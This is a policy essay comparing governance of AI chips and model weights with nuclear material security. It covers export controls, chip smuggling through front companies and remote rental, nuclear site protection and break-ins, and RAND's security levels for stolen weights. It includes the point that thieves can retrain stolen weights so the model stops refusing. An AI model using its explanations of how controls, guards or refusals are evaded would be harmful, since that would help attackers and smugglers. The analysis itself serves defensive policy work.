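If AI has a scarce ingredient, it is chips. People can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, and governments are bad at preventing it. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) uses that example in an early case for governing AI through compute.

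"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" argues that chips have four properties useful for governing AI. Large clusters are easy to detect, since one with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Whoever holds a chip can stop everyone else from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Very few companies can make the best ones. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. No company dominates uranium enrichment to that degree.

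Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient, and owners would report every resale or move. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and would supervise the scrapping of old ones. The plan assumes that training compute predicts a model's ability, and the paper cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between training compute and benchmark scores. The plan mainly targets "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

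Chips don't emit radiation, which makes diversion harder to spot. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts this among the main limits of the comparison. But engineers can add security features to chips that uranium lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest firmware that works out a chip's location from how long signals take to reach it from several known points. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so a chip that answers within a millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up. The method is accurate enough to tell which country a chip is in, and the chip could then shut itself down if it isn't allowed there.

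Some proposals add a bargain modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons renounced them and accepted inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" is one example. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens training a model to enriching uranium and proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Panda thinks it will be hard to find terms that suit countries that have advanced AI, those that nearly have it and those that don't.

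AI chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because they are reusable machines for making the dangerous product. But each bomb needs its own kilograms of fissile material, while one set of model weights can serve any number of users. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Controlling chips can therefore make it hard to build a model, but it does little to stop someone from using one that they have stolen or that its developer has released.

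### Export controls and smuggling in late 2026

Horowitz and Kahn reject the comparison mainly because they think AI has no input that governments can reliably withhold. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. They think the American, Dutch, Taiwanese and Japanese hold on chipmaking is temporary, and that controls only delay other countries.

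American policy towards China is the best test of this so far. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* traces the policy from October 2022, when Washington restricted sales of advanced chips. A year later Washington tightened the rules to stop Nvidia from selling chips designed to fall just below the limits. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended licensing to the whole world, but the Trump administration never enforced that rule.

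Since then Washington has loosened some controls and tightened others. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register changed how the Commerce Department handles applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the best. The department used to presume it would deny them and now judges each one separately. According to licensing data that a House committee released in November, officials approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The approvals suggest that Washington sees chips as a valuable export with some military uses, not as the equivalent of bomb material.

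Many other chips arrived illegally. *Chip Smuggling* (A Plebe's Site, 2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. At the top of that range, they could make up a third of China's computing capacity. By Barnett's figures for training, even the lowest estimate would be enough for about three of the largest clusters. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China.

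The Megaspeed case shows how a buyer can get round a licensing system without physically smuggling chips. McGuire (2026) gives the chronology in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* In October 2023, Washington barred sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. About three weeks later, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a newly created Singapore company, and within four days Megaspeed was a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. With a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing, it bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, and it needed no licence because on paper it was Singaporean.

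Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers went on supplying it. Investigators have not yet established how many chips went to China or what Nvidia knew. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that he blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells to computer makers who sell to others. The nuclear smuggling network of A.Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment programme, also used front companies to buy and sell centrifuge parts for years.

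Uranium smugglers have to move the material itself, but a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia, use them over the internet and receive the trained model the same way, leaving no illegal shipment for customs officers to find. Until November, American controls covered where chips went and mostly did not restrict remote use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a change.

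Under the new rule, which took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that the limit equals about 750 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule can also apply to chips a data centre already has, if it starts serving such customers. Sellers must also check who owns the data centre's customers. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences for their own purchases, with exceptions for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule also removed an export control on model weights, a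 part of the Biden rule that nobody had enforced.

The controls still have gaps. McGuire points out that companies can sell chips to Chinese firms inside the United States without a licence, and thinks Megaspeed may have got chips this way. McGuire expects Congress to tighten the controls by the end of the year through one bill that would keep Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months and another on chipmaking machines. Reuters reports that Congress may also attach the Chip Security Act, which would require chips to verify their location, to the annual defence bill. Nvidia already offers this feature as optional software but opposes making it compulsory.

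So far the evidence mostly supports Horowitz and Kahn on excludability. Analysts told AFP that Chinese developers still train on Nvidia's best chips, and that domestic alternatives are slower, more expensive and use more power. The controls have made China's AI more expensive without cutting off its supply of chips. But chips have been harder to control than nuclear material, because the customers are large companies in a rich country that makes chips itself, whereas a terrorist group seeking nuclear material could not have raised financing like Megaspeed's.

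Chip controls can also work despite losses that would be disastrous with uranium. The world has well over a thousand tonnes of highly enriched uranium, so stealing one part in 40,000 of it could give a thief enough for a bomb. A few hundred missing chips would not be enough to train a frontier model today, though this advantage will last only as long as training needs a great many chips.

### Ordinary users

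Critics including Klyman and Piliero argue that no line separates peaceful from harmful AI, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Restricting AI chips would also cost much more than restricting uranium does, since nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, as Horowitz and Kahn point out.

Sastry and colleagues would answer that governments need to watch only a small share of chips, which would not include gamers' graphics cards. They think it neither feasible nor desirable to regulate every use of AI, but most frontier work takes place in a fairly small number of large data centres. In 2023 only about 140 data centres were in the size class of one that Microsoft used to train GPT-4.

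However, a company that buys 50,000 chips for one of those large data centres to answer customers' questions can use them to train a model the next day, whereas a country that buys reactor fuel can't put it in a bomb without further enrichment, which takes a plant it doesn't have. The nearest counterpart to selling fuel is selling access to a finished model while keeping both the chips and the weights at home. Most AI companies already do this with their best models, but a foreign government may not want to depend on that access.

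### A limit that moves

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government before training a model with more than 10^26 operations. A threshold like this is the closest thing in AI to the "significant quantity" used for nuclear material. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, as Panda pointed out, and the amount needed for any given ability keeps falling as developers find better methods and data.

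If the computation needed falls threefold a year, an AI capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 in one year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. It would then fall well below the limit that covers it today. If nuclear physics worked this way, the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 would shrink to 2.8 kilograms in two years.

The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. Newer estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, offers a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025)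 also has a median of about ten, but its individual estimates run from 2 to 400, and it calls the method quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests about sixtyfold for developers catching up with what others have already done. MIRI, where Barnett also works, worries that governments are losing the ability to restrain AI.

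The table applies these rates to a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train now. Under the new American rule, a Chinese company can rent up to 750 H100s abroad. The last column shows how long those chips would take to train the capability two years from now, assuming each performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak. Today they would need more than ten years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after two years | Training time on 750 H100s |
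|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.6 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 14 months |
| 10-fold | 1 × 10^24 | 5 to 6 weeks |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10^22 | 1 to 2 days |

The estimates are uncertain because companies rarely publish how much compute they use and because models outgrow the benchmarks that measure them. Some of the gains are also available only to developers with access to a stronger model to learn from. DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of a larger one, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 per cent of its training compute.

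Small clusters may benefit less from algorithmic progress than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 could come from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. In its experiments, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the pattern holds at larger sizes, the biggest developers get most of the gain, and small clusters stay safer for longer. But the largest training run the paper discusses is about 100,000 times the size of its largest experiment.

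Sastry and colleagues accept that regulators would have to lower the limit every year. With training efficiency improving tenfold a year, a limit of 10^26 would have to drop to 10^24 within two years, which would bring in many smaller developers and much harmless work. Barnett concludes that a limit meant to last more than a few months would also need restrictions on research into more efficient training. That would seriously change the nuclear comparison, because governments would be trying to control knowledge, which nuclear policy largely avoids having to do.

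Falling compute requirements do less damage to chip controls meant only to keep a country ahead of a rival. The leader benefits from better methods too, so a country with ten times the compute can keep its advantage while both sides improve. Horowitz and Kahn think AI competition works this way because AI's value rises gradually with performance, whereas even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception. Keeping a dangerous ability away from terrorists depends instead on the absolute amount of compute required, so chip controls are likely to weaken most over time for this purpose, which is the one Hendrycks and colleagues care about most.

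### Why only nine states have the bomb

Supporters of chip control can point out that nuclear supply controls were also leaky, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons. Experts in the 1960s expected far more, and in March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear programme at Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that forecasters assumed the obstacles were technical. When India tested a device in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and incentives to follow. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa built weapons, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989.

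Robichaud gives four reasons. American and Soviet security guarantees made a national bomb less useful to their allies, who could lose that protection if they built one. After India's test, exporting countries drew up a "trigger list" of equipment that they would sell only under IAEA inspection. States that pursued the bomb risked sanctions or air strikes, such as Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq and Syria. A norm against acquiring nuclear weapons also took hold, and most governments came to see little value in having them.

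These reasons are hard to separate, but the countries that held back give some idea of how much they mattered. Sweden, Canada, Australia, Japan and West Germany all appeared on lists of likely nuclear powers and had the industry to try. About two dozen countries still keep some capacity to build a bomb as a hedge. Supply controls can't explain why these states stopped, since they could have made their own material. Robichaud concludes that most of them weighed the pros and cons and decided against building a bomb. Supply controls probably mattered more for poorer countries with determined leaders. They made those countries' programmes slower, more expensive and easier to detect, but Pakistan and North Korea still succeeded. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* gives more credit to a "robust nonproliferation regime", though that regime includes the treaty and its norms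 as well as export controls.

If most nuclear restraint came from states that didn't want the bomb, it gives little reason to expect similar restraint with AI chips. A country that gave up nuclear weapons could still have nuclear power and an ally's protection. Giving up advanced AI would also mean giving up much of its economic benefit, which few governments seem willing to do. Robichaud still hopes for norms against particular uses and designs, such as systems that could escape human control, and points out that the nuclear rules were weak at first and took three decades to become strict.

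Security guarantees, sanctions and treaties work on governments, which have allies, trade and territory to lose. A terrorist group has much less to lose, and it can't build an enrichment plant. Its only realistic route to a nuclear bomb is to obtain fissile material that a state has already made, so preventing terrorists from getting a bomb depends mostly on the people who guard that material.

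## How nuclear sites are guarded against thieves and terrorists

In the early 1970s the American nuclear industry expected to recover plutonium from used reactor fuel and sell it as new fuel, which would have put bomb material in commercial factories and on public roads. In *Nuclear theft* (1974), Mason Willrich, a lawyer, and Theodore Taylor, who had designed nuclear weapons, warned that a small group with stolen material could threaten many lives and a country's social order. Within three years both men were on the panel advising the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) on a study of proliferation and safeguards.

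### Why the guards concentrate on material

More than 90 per cent of the work and money in the Manhattan Project went into producing the fissile material, and the rest went into designing and building the bomb. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, gave this figure to Canadian members of parliament in testimony published by openparliament.ca.

A group that got hold of enough nuclear material would be past the hardest part of building a bomb. *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* (Wier and Bunn, 2006) warned against exaggerating the danger, since a nuclear attack might be one of the most difficult missions a terrorist group could attempt, but found few grounds for confidence that a highly capable group would fail once it had the material. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) still describes access to material as the main bottleneck.

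### Grading the material

Guarding all radioactive material as if it were a bomb would be too expensive, so governments grade material by how useful it would be to a bomb maker. The table shows part of the IAEA's recommended scale, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reproduces in *Appendix M to Part 110*. The uranium figures count only uranium-235.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
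|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | 500 g to 2 kg | 15 g to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 5 kg or more | 1 to 5 kg | 15 g to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent | none | 10 kg or more | 1 to 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched to less than 10 per cent | none | none | 10 kg or more |

Category I gets the strongest protection. It begins at a quarter of the IAEA's "significant quantity" for plutonium and a fifth of the one for uranium, which leaves a margin in case a thief steals more than once. Fresh fuel for an ordinary power reactor never rises above Category III, however much a plant holds. The table covers material that has not been in a reactor, because used fuel is too radioactive to handle safely.

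The NRC oversees only two Category I sites, a BWX Technologies plant in Virginia and a Nuclear Fuel Services plant in Tennessee. The Department of Energy looks after the much larger military stocks. Nuclear power stations also have armed guards, mainly to prevent sabotage, because an attacker who wrecked the cooling system could cause a large release of radiation.

### The design basis threat

A site manager can't plan against every imaginable attacker, so the government describes the ones the site must be able to defeat. This description, called the design basis threat, covers the attackers' characteristics, equipment and tactics, and it includes disloyal employees. The IAEA added the idea to its recommendations in 1999, according to a history from DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry. In the United States, all nuclear power stations and Category I sites must be able to stop a sabotage attack,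 and the two Category I sites must also be able to stop a theft.

The description of the attackers turns the vague question of whether a site is secure into one that can be tested. It also determines which attackers owners must pay to defend against. American rules leave attacks by an enemy state to the government, so a nuclear company is not expected to hold off a foreign army with its own staff.

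A site can meet the standard and still be unready for a real attacker. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) recounts how the NRC increased the size of the attacking force assumed in American rules after September 2001, despite industry objections about cost. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, adds that the NRC has never required plants to defend against attacks by jets or drones. The design basis threat therefore reflects a decision about how much protection is worth buying, as well as a forecast of what attackers will do.

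### Detection, delay and response

The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, non-binding guidance published in July 2025, divides protection into detection, delay and response.

Detection starts when a sensor or a person picks up something unusual and ends when somebody has worked out what caused the alarm. The chance of detecting an intruder is therefore the chance of picking them up multiplied by the chance of judging the alarm correctly. If a sensor picks up 95 per cent of intruders and guards judge 90 per cent of its alarms correctly, the site detects about 86 per cent of intruders. If guards have seen so many false alarms that they take only half of the real ones seriously, the figure falls to about 48 per cent, although the sensor works as well as before.

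Delay is the time that walls, doors and locks add to the attackers' task. Response is the work of the guards, who must arrive before the attackers finish and then stop them.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a text for an international training course, gives the standard measure:

effectiveness = chance of interruption × chance of neutralization

Interruption means that enough guards reach the attackers in time. Neutralization means that the guards then win, whether the attackers surrender, flee or die. If the guards have a 90 per cent chance of arriving in time and an 80 per cent chance of winning once there, effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so about seven attacks in ten would fail.

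Multiplying the chance that guards interrupt an attack by the chance that they then defeat the attackers shows where money would be wasted. If the chance of interruption is only 30 per cent, even unbeatable guards can't raise effectiveness above 30 per cent, because they arrive too late most of the time.

Delay helps the guards only if it comes after detection. Suppose thieves need 10 minutes to get through an outer wall, 3 minutes to open a vault and 2 minutes to leave with the material, and guards arrive 6 minutes after an alarm. The guards arrive in time if the alarm sounds when the thieves start on the wall, but a minute too late if it sounds only once the thieves are through it.

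| Design | Time left for the thieves when the alarm sounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds when the vault opens | 2 minutes | Guards are 4 minutes late |
| Same alarm, but the wall takes 30 minutes | 2 minutes | Guards are 4 minutes late |
| Alarm sounds when the thieves get through the wall | 5 minutes | Guards are 1 minute late |
| Same early alarm, and the vault takes 8 minutes | 10 minutes | Guards have 4 minutes to spare |

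A thicker wall that delays thieves by 20 more minutes makes no difference if nobody knows they are there. Five extra minutes at the vault, after an early alarm, can give guards enough time to save the material. The Sandia text calls this the principle of timely detection. Even a reliable alarm doesn't make guards any more likely to stop the thieves if it sounds too late for them to act.

Several early sensors can detect intruders that a single sensor would miss. Two sensors that each have a 70 per cent chance of detecting an intruder will together miss only 9 per cent of intruders, provided they fail independently. A power cut that disables both would break that assumption.

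A site's overall score is the score of its weakest route, because analysts assume that attackers will choose it. A site that scores 0.72 on one route and 0.45 on another scores 0.45 overall, and strengthening the better route would not raise it.

These figures are less exact than they look. Engineers can test a sensor hundreds of times, but they can't do the same with a real gunfight, so analysts estimate the chance of neutralization from simulations, exercises and expert opinion. The IAEA recommends combining several methods for this reason. Sandia's teachers also insisted that the chances of interruption and neutralization should refer to the same attack, because guards who arrive one at a time may interrupt a theft early and still lose the fight.

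### Mock attacks

Mock attacks, which the NRC calls force-on-force exercises, are the closest thing to a real test. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* describes how the agency ran them in 2025. Every three years, inspectors visit each power station and Category I site, study its defences and act out attacks on a model of it. They then write scenarios aimed at its likely weak points, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command. A mock attack team carries out these scenarios against some of the guards, using simulated weapons and explosives, while other guards continue to protect the site.

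The NRC completed 33 exercises at 18 sites in 2025 and cancelled three, two because of the weather and one because of the government shutdown. It judged the defence effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. A marginal result means that the guards prevented the worst outcome but did not stop the attackers from "destroying" some of their targets. Since 2018, the NRC has judged the defence ineffective in eight exercises, an average of one a year.

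Plants used to do far worse on these tests. Lyman writes that 27 of the 57 plants tested under an earlier version by 1998 had failed, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. The NRC ended that programme the same year, brought it back after staff complained to the press, and redesigned it after the attacks of September 2001. Congress made such tests compulsory in 2005. Lyman accepts that plants have become much better at stopping attackers, and puts the current failure rate at 5 to 10 per cent of plants a year.

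Some of the improvement may come from changes to the test, and guards who know the date of an exercise are more alert than they would be on an ordinary night. The results also concern sabotage much more than theft. Only one of the 18 inspections in 2025 was at a Category I site, so the public can learn very little from the high pass rate about how well guards would protect bomb material.

In a 2026 background paper, NRC staff wrote that mock attacks still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't readily see in security plans. They listed three protections against conflicts of interest: an independent attack team, standard equipment, and scenarios written by the agency with little input from the site's owner. However, the attack teams are not fully independent, because industry bodies manage them under the supervision of NRC inspectors.

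None of the three protections applies when an owner runs its own exercise. Yet in April 2026 the NRC decided that it will merely observe one exercise run by each owner after the round of tests that ends in 2028. The agency says its wider changes will cut unnecessary burdens, as President Trump ordered in 2025. The industry's lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, had asked the NRC to stop running the exercises. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticized the decision as soon as it was public, and Lyman thinks it may conflict with the 2005 law. Owners have little reason to choose the attack most likely to defeat their guards, though an exercise they run is still better than a paper review.

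### Y-12, 2012

Real intruders have tested the security of two sites that held large amounts of highly enriched uranium. The first is the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States processes and stores uranium for its nuclear weapons. *Security Snafu* (Liang, 2012) reports that on 28 July 2012 three antiwar activists, including an 82-year-old nun, reached the outside of the building that stores the uranium and painted slogans on it.

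The Energy Department inspector general's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) attributed the breach to "multiple system failures on several levels", including "troubling displays of ineptitude in responding to alarms". The site had also failed to maintain critical security equipment and relied too much on compensatory measures, such as extra patrols in place of a broken sensor.

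Detection failed at Y-12 after the alarms went off, because guards did not deal with them properly. Thicker walls would not have helped, since delaying intruders is useless until somebody believes the alarm.

When inspectors came to test the guards' knowledge after the break-in, one noticed a copy of the next day's test in the patrol vehicle of the officer escorting him, according to a later review by the DOE Office of Inspector General. Officials suspended the testing and rewrote the questions. A test shows little about a guard force that has seen it in advance, which is one reason the independence of mock attacks matters.

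Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on physical security upgrades but still had no comprehensive method for managing its security and access systems together, according to a 2015 audit. POGO, a group that monitors government waste, cites the audit in *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*.

The activists never entered the building and did not want the uranium, so the break-in shows that the outer defences were bad but not whether armed thieves could have got past the inner ones.

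### Pelindaba, 2007

Armed and violent raiders attacked Pelindaba, a nuclear research centre near Pretoria that still held the uranium from South Africa's dismantled warheads. *The assault on Pelindaba*, by the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, puts the amount at nearly a quarter of a ton.

Shortly after midnight on 8 November 2007, four gunmen got past several layers of security and into the site's emergency control centre. A second group came through another part of the fence. Anton Gerber, who ran the control centre, told CBS News that he heard a noise, looked through a crack in the door and saw the four men coming towards him. A firefighter fought them while a colleague called for help. The attackers shot and badly wounded one man before both groups fled, and nobody has ever caught them.

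The purpose of the Pelindaba raid remains in dispute. South Africa's government called it a routine burglary. According to the Center for Public Integrity, many American officials disagreed, and an unpublished independent investigation ordered by the head of the state company that runs the site also contradicted the government's account. Al Jazeera's *Spy Cables*, based on leaked intelligence documents, reported that South African spies blamed China and rejected the theory that the men were terrorists seeking a weapon. IAEA experts who later visited said there was "no evidence that sensitive nuclear areas were under any threat", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA concludes lessons of Pelindaba break-in*.

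Even the most reassuring of these accounts reflects badly on the guards. Armed men reached the room where staff were supposed to manage emergencies, and they were stopped by a person who happened to be in the way, not by the alarm system. The company that runs the site later acknowledged that the raiders had known about its security measures in advance, which suggests help from inside. But they were not at the uranium store when they fled, and its own defences were never tested. If the intelligence documents are right, Pelindaba was raided by a foreign state, not by terrorists.

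### What the trafficking figures show

Break-ins at nuclear sites are rare, but radioactive material still goes missing regularly. The IAEA keeps a database of cases in which nuclear or other radioactive material has escaped official control. States reported 4,626 such incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Of these, 359 probably involved trafficking or malicious use, 3,147 probably did not, and the intent in the other 1,120 was unclear. The yearly total rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of older incidents.

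Few of these incidents involved material for a bomb. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 14 per cent involved nuclear material of any kind. Most of the missing items were radioactive sources from industry and medicine, which thieves may take for their resale or scrap value. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* reports that, by the end of 2019, only 14 of 290 cases of trafficking or malicious use had involved the ingredients of a bomb, with highly enriched uranium in 12 and plutonium in two.

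Most seizures of material that could be used in a weapon were of only a few grams, and the last seizure of kilograms was in 1994. The IAEA describes most traffickers as opportunists with little planning or skill, though a few cases in the past decade involved better organised and better funded groups.

Many thefts happen outside the fences, while material is being moved. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) counts 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993, almost 55 per cent of them during transport. In the past decade the share was nearly 70 per cent. In most of the transport cases nobody has recovered the material. According to the Sandia training text, lorries are hard to protect because they have to be compact and light, so they can't carry thick walls. The drivers and escorts must do most of the detection and all of the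 immediate response.

The database has serious gaps because reporting is voluntary and covers only incidents that someone noticed. The IAEA does not know how many illegal sales have succeeded. A few seized grams may be all the thief had, or a sample from a larger stock.

If police seized kilograms of bomb material once every ten years on average, a gap as long as the 31 years since 1994 would happen by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. At one seizure every 20 years, it would happen about 20 per cent of the time. The gap is therefore good evidence against frequent large thefts that end in a seizure, weak evidence against rare ones, and no evidence about undiscovered thefts.

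### Overstated threat or good luck

Sceptics can point out that no terrorist group has ever built a nuclear bomb, and that the one raid on a store of bomb-grade uranium may have had nothing to do with terrorism. *Nuclear Terrorism*, a 2006 review essay on two books, calls the threat of terrorists building a bomb from stolen material "greatly exaggerated", but adds that the danger is too serious for complacency.

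Bunn and Wier (2005), in *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism*, argue that each of the usual reassurances has some truth in it but is a weak foundation for the world's security. One reassurance, which experts often gave before September 2001, was that terrorists want many people watching, not many people dead. Lyman gives an example of a nuclear plant that was spared partly by luck. Al-Qaeda considered the plant, near New York, as a target for the September 2001 attacks but decided against it partly because the planners wrongly believed that the airspace around it was protected.

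Both sides have good evidence, but mostly on different questions. The sceptics have the better evidence on the number of people able and willing to steal bomb material, which seems to be very small. Those who stress luck have the better evidence on the guards, who failed at both Y-12 and Pelindaba against intruders who were not after the uranium, or at least did not reach it. Weak guards can look strong for decades if there are few capable thieves to test them.

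A small yearly risk also adds up over time. If the chance of a catastrophic theft were one in a thousand each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be almost 5 per cent, and a single failure could kill tens of thousands of people. That is a good reason to pay for guards even if the sceptics are right that such a theft is very unlikely in any given year.

The number of capable attackers could also grow. Lackner and Kara report on 2025 meetings, funded by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, between nuclear security specialists and AI developers. The participants thought AI would help attackers mostly by processing large amounts of scattered technical information, which could make less capable groups better at choosing targets and planning attacks. They did not expect entirely new kinds of attack, and some doubted that the newest models add much to older software.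 At the best-protected sites, an attacker would still probably have to get in physically.

Developers can train a model to refuse such requests and can cut off customers who keep trying. Neither protection works once someone steals the model's weights, since the thief can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it where the developer can't see.

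## How AI developers guard model weights

Nuclear security focuses on fissile material because producing it is most of the work of building a bomb. Training is likewise most of the work of building a frontier model, and its result is stored in one file of weights, so protecting that file from theft is the closest AI equivalent to guarding fissile material.

### What a thief gains

Most later work on this subject builds on a 2024 study by RAND, a non-profit American research institute. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that price, $78 million would buy more than 11 trillion words. A thief with the weights would also need the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but could perhaps infer it from the weights.

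A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and got a key to the company's models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's own account. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the model.

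Research ideas are also worth stealing, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal them. Weights are easier to guard because those of a frontier model fill terabytes and most people who work with the model never need to copy them, whereas an idea may be a few lines of code that an engineer can remember.

### RAND's five levels

For the 2024 study, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Some are everyday hacking, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others involve bribing an employee, tampering with equipment on its way to the data centre, or storming the building. Attackers have used the great majority of the 38 methods against real targets. One tool, a $180 USB cable, can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

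The experts then estimated how likely five classes of attacker were to succeed with each method in a single operation against an ordinary technology company. RAND's press release (2024) gave the example of a flaw in a model's machine-learning software. An amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting one, and the most capable state more than 80 per cent. Eight of the 38 methods were probably feasible for states but not for criminals.

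Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker. A system reaches the level if it would probably stop that class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-step logins, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
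| SL3 | Organised criminal groups, industrial spies, terrorists, disloyal employees | Very few programs that can touch the weights, approval by more than one person, decoys for intruders |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection, supervision of everyone who enters |

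Ordinary encryption protects model weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls that computer can then read them. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed part of its own hardware, which even the machine's administrator can't look into. The experts overwhelmingly saw this as the next step, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for commercial services.

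The levels also differ in how many independent layers of defence an attacker must get through: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If a state's hackers had an even chance against each layer, and the layers failed independently, they would get through two layers 25 per cent of the time, four about 6 per cent of the time and eight 0.4 per cent of the time. But if one administrator's stolen login opened six of the eight layers at SL5, the hackers would have only two left to get through.

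As at a nuclear site, the least protected route to theft matters most. A company may encrypt its weights, vet its staff and post guards, but an attacker could still steal a forgotten copy from a test server.

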